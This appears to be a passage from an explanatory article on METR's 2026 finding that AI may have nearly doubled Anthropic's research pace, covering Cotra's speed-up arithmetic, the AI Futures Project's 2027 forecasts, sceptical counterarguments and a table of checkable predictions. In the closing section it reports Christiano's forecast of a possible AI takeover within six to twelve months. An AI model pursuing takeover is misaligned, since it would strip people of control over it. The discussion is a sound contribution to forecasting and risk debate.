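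The study mainly covers AI that helps people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

Even so, Anthropic may have crossed an early-warning threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, with AI as a plausible cause. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Using the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

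### Why doubling the pace takes much more than double the work

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it is the most important evidence on AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. AI research assistants speed up only the second part. If s is the share of earlier progress that came from better algorithms, and algorithms now improve m times as fast, then

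overall pace = (1 − s) + s × m

For the overall pace to double, m must be 3 if s is a half, or 2.5 if s is two-thirds. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3.

But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so speeding up labour by a factor L speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor m of only √L. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she takes m to be 2 to 3, which makes L 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, and it is close to the 12-fold speed-up in the staff polls.

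The answer is very sensitive to METR's numbers. The table shows the results of applying Cotra's two steps, without the final adjustment, to several overall speed-ups that METR considered or reported. The calculations assume that AI causes 80% of each speed-up and that s is between a half and two-thirds.

| Overall pace | Pace with AI's share only | Speed-up of researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 to 2.2 times |
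| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 2.2 to 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 4.3 to 6 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 12 to 18 times |

If the estimate that includes all developers is right, AI makes researchers a little more than twice as fast, which would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the estimate of 1.9 times is right, Greenblatt's forecast was far off, and so was nearly everyone else's.

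### The AI Futures Project returns to 2027

The group behind AI 2027 had already moved its dates earlier once in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for this from three years of work to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* changed the dates only slightly.

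A much larger change came five days after METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR's figures give roughly the same result, since 80% of a 90% speed-up is 72%.

They now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the study, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance of AI that is better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

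They got there by several routes.

| Method | Main assumption | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about research keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Reported speed-up | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation as they have so far | Late 2027 |
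| Speed-up per ECI point | Each point on the index multiplies the speed-up by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Better software alone is enough for progress to run away | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

"Research taste" means knowing which experiments are worth running. The first method extends its recent growth in a straight line and leaves out further speed-up from automation. The date is earlier or later depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters.

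The second method gives the latest date. That date could be too late, because speed-ups may grow faster than exponentially once AI automates whole tasks. It could also be too early, because people overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

The third method extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. In a similar extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and would plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first.

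The speed-up per ECI point implies a date of December if the staff's reports are accurate, or July if AI contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier, because the same speed-up must then have built up in less time. Davidson's simple model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming that software improvements can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is the main point in dispute.

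The last method runs the group's existing model with many combinations of parameters and keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate. In the typical one of these runs, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with AI models' failures at planning research in Epoch AI's October trial. The date moves later when the group also requires the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because progress then starts more slowly.

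The agreement among the six methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because most of them use data from one company or METR's interpretation of those data. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the speed-up, several of the dates are too early.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Its inputs help explain why. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled coding speed at the leading companies. He had weighed an Anthropic staff survey, in which the average reported speed-up was fourfold, against METR's trial, which pointed to 1.04 to 1.2 times. By Cotra's formulas, doubling the speed of all research work, not just coding, makes overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. For overall progress to reach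 1.7 times, the underlying speed-up would have had to rise from two to between four and six times in three months.

When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, they also lowered their estimate of how much AI would help research before coding was fully automated. This was a large part of why the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. After METR's study, Lifland and colleagues considered whether wrong parameter values or flaws in the model's structure had misled them, but reached no firm conclusion. Because the model missed so badly in three months, its forecasts for the following year don't deserve much trust, even when filtered to fit the new data.

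### The case for later dates

The most direct challenge is that Anthropic may have caught up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that reasoning models made the best ECI scores rise about twice as fast that year, and that this speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the best scores overall are not rising at four times the original rate. Coding agents in 2024 were not good enough for anyone to credit them with the first speed-up, so large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both.

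METR agrees that other factors played a large part in the fast pace of late 2025. The disagreement is over why that pace lasted until October 2026. OpenAI's earlier speed-up also lasted, at a roughly steady rate, without much help from AI, so the fact that this one lasted doesn't by itself show that AI was responsible. METR's reasons for thinking AI was responsible are part of the redacted evidence.

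*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which would still be a speed-up, but a smaller one.

Computing power may also explain more of the speed-up than METR's headline suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli thinks the computing power used for experiments is a likely cause of the speed-up. If so, AI contributed less to it, and the pace will depend on how quickly Anthropic can keep adding chips.

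Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training computation and in human research staff to slow. If half of earlier progress came from computing power and its growth halved, then under Cotra's formula algorithms would have to improve 3.5 times as fast as before to double the overall pace, compared with three times without the slowdown. Researchers would have to work about 12 times as fast, instead of nine.

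Experiments take time as well as chips, and FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to AI 2027's original numbers, treated that time as a significant bottleneck because real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years to give results. Cotra's square-root rule has no such limit, since quadrupling the labour always doubles the progress. Amdahl's law would cap the gain no matter how fast the researchers became.

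Davidson argues that a doubled pace already rules out the strongest version of this objection, in which extra labour hardly helps without extra computing power. He considers a later bottleneck more plausible, and the doubled pace doesn't rule that out. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers would need larger training runs to discover or benefit from them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early bottleneck, although Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis too.

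METR's result covers well-specified tasks, not work that no program can check, and Naam found far shorter horizons on real research work than on METR's tests. Tadepalli adds that automating AI research is only the first step. People who expect superintelligence much later often argue that AI would still need data from other fields, which a faster AI laboratory can't produce by itself. METR's study contains no evidence on that question, so it shouldn't change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck generally plausible but hasn't examined it closely.

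*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) made a broader argument in September, before METR's study. Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

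Naam could be right about the explosion even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, because a company could automate its research without setting off an explosion. Davidson also separates the two questions. The study strongly persuaded him that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderately persuaded him that an explosion will follow.

### Dates that can be checked

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions to the study. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence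 in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

A deliberate slowdown would leave many of these forecasts untested. OpenAI showed that a slowdown is possible when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer after a security incident. A partial restriction, however, may achieve little. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

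METR's March 2025 forecast could prove too cautious. If the horizon keeps doubling at the pace METR reported in November, it will reach one month of work in spring 2027, well before the interval METR gave.

The table's last column gives the observation that would refute each forecast or, if the forecaster gave only a possibility or a probability, the observation that would count most against it.

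| Who | When | Prediction | By when | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | By spring 2027, no system meets every clause of Amodei's definition |
| METR | March 2025 | 50% horizon of one month on software tasks | Late 2028 to early 2031 | The horizon reaches 167 hours before late 2028, or is still shorter after early 2031 |
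| OpenAI | October 2025 | Research intern | September 2026 (OpenAI says it met this) | In an outside test, agents with human direction fail most well-defined research tasks of a few days |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | People still have to choose the questions and rescue most projects |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI is possible | January 2027 to January 2028 | Counts against it: agents still can't reliably do week-long work in early 2028 |
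| Naam | September 2026 | The self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself | No date | Progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in computing power or staff |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, probably | End of 2027 | Counts against it: AI research teams still do worse than the best people working without AI |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35 to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | End of 2027 | No single outcome, because the odds are close to even |
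| Christiano | November 2026 | Takeover by AI is possible | May to November 2027 | Counts against it: progress in 2027 is no faster than in 2026 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 | Top experts still beat AI at important kinds of mental work after 2030 |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | Superintelligence is unlikely | End of 2027 | Counts against it: AI matches or beats top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028 |
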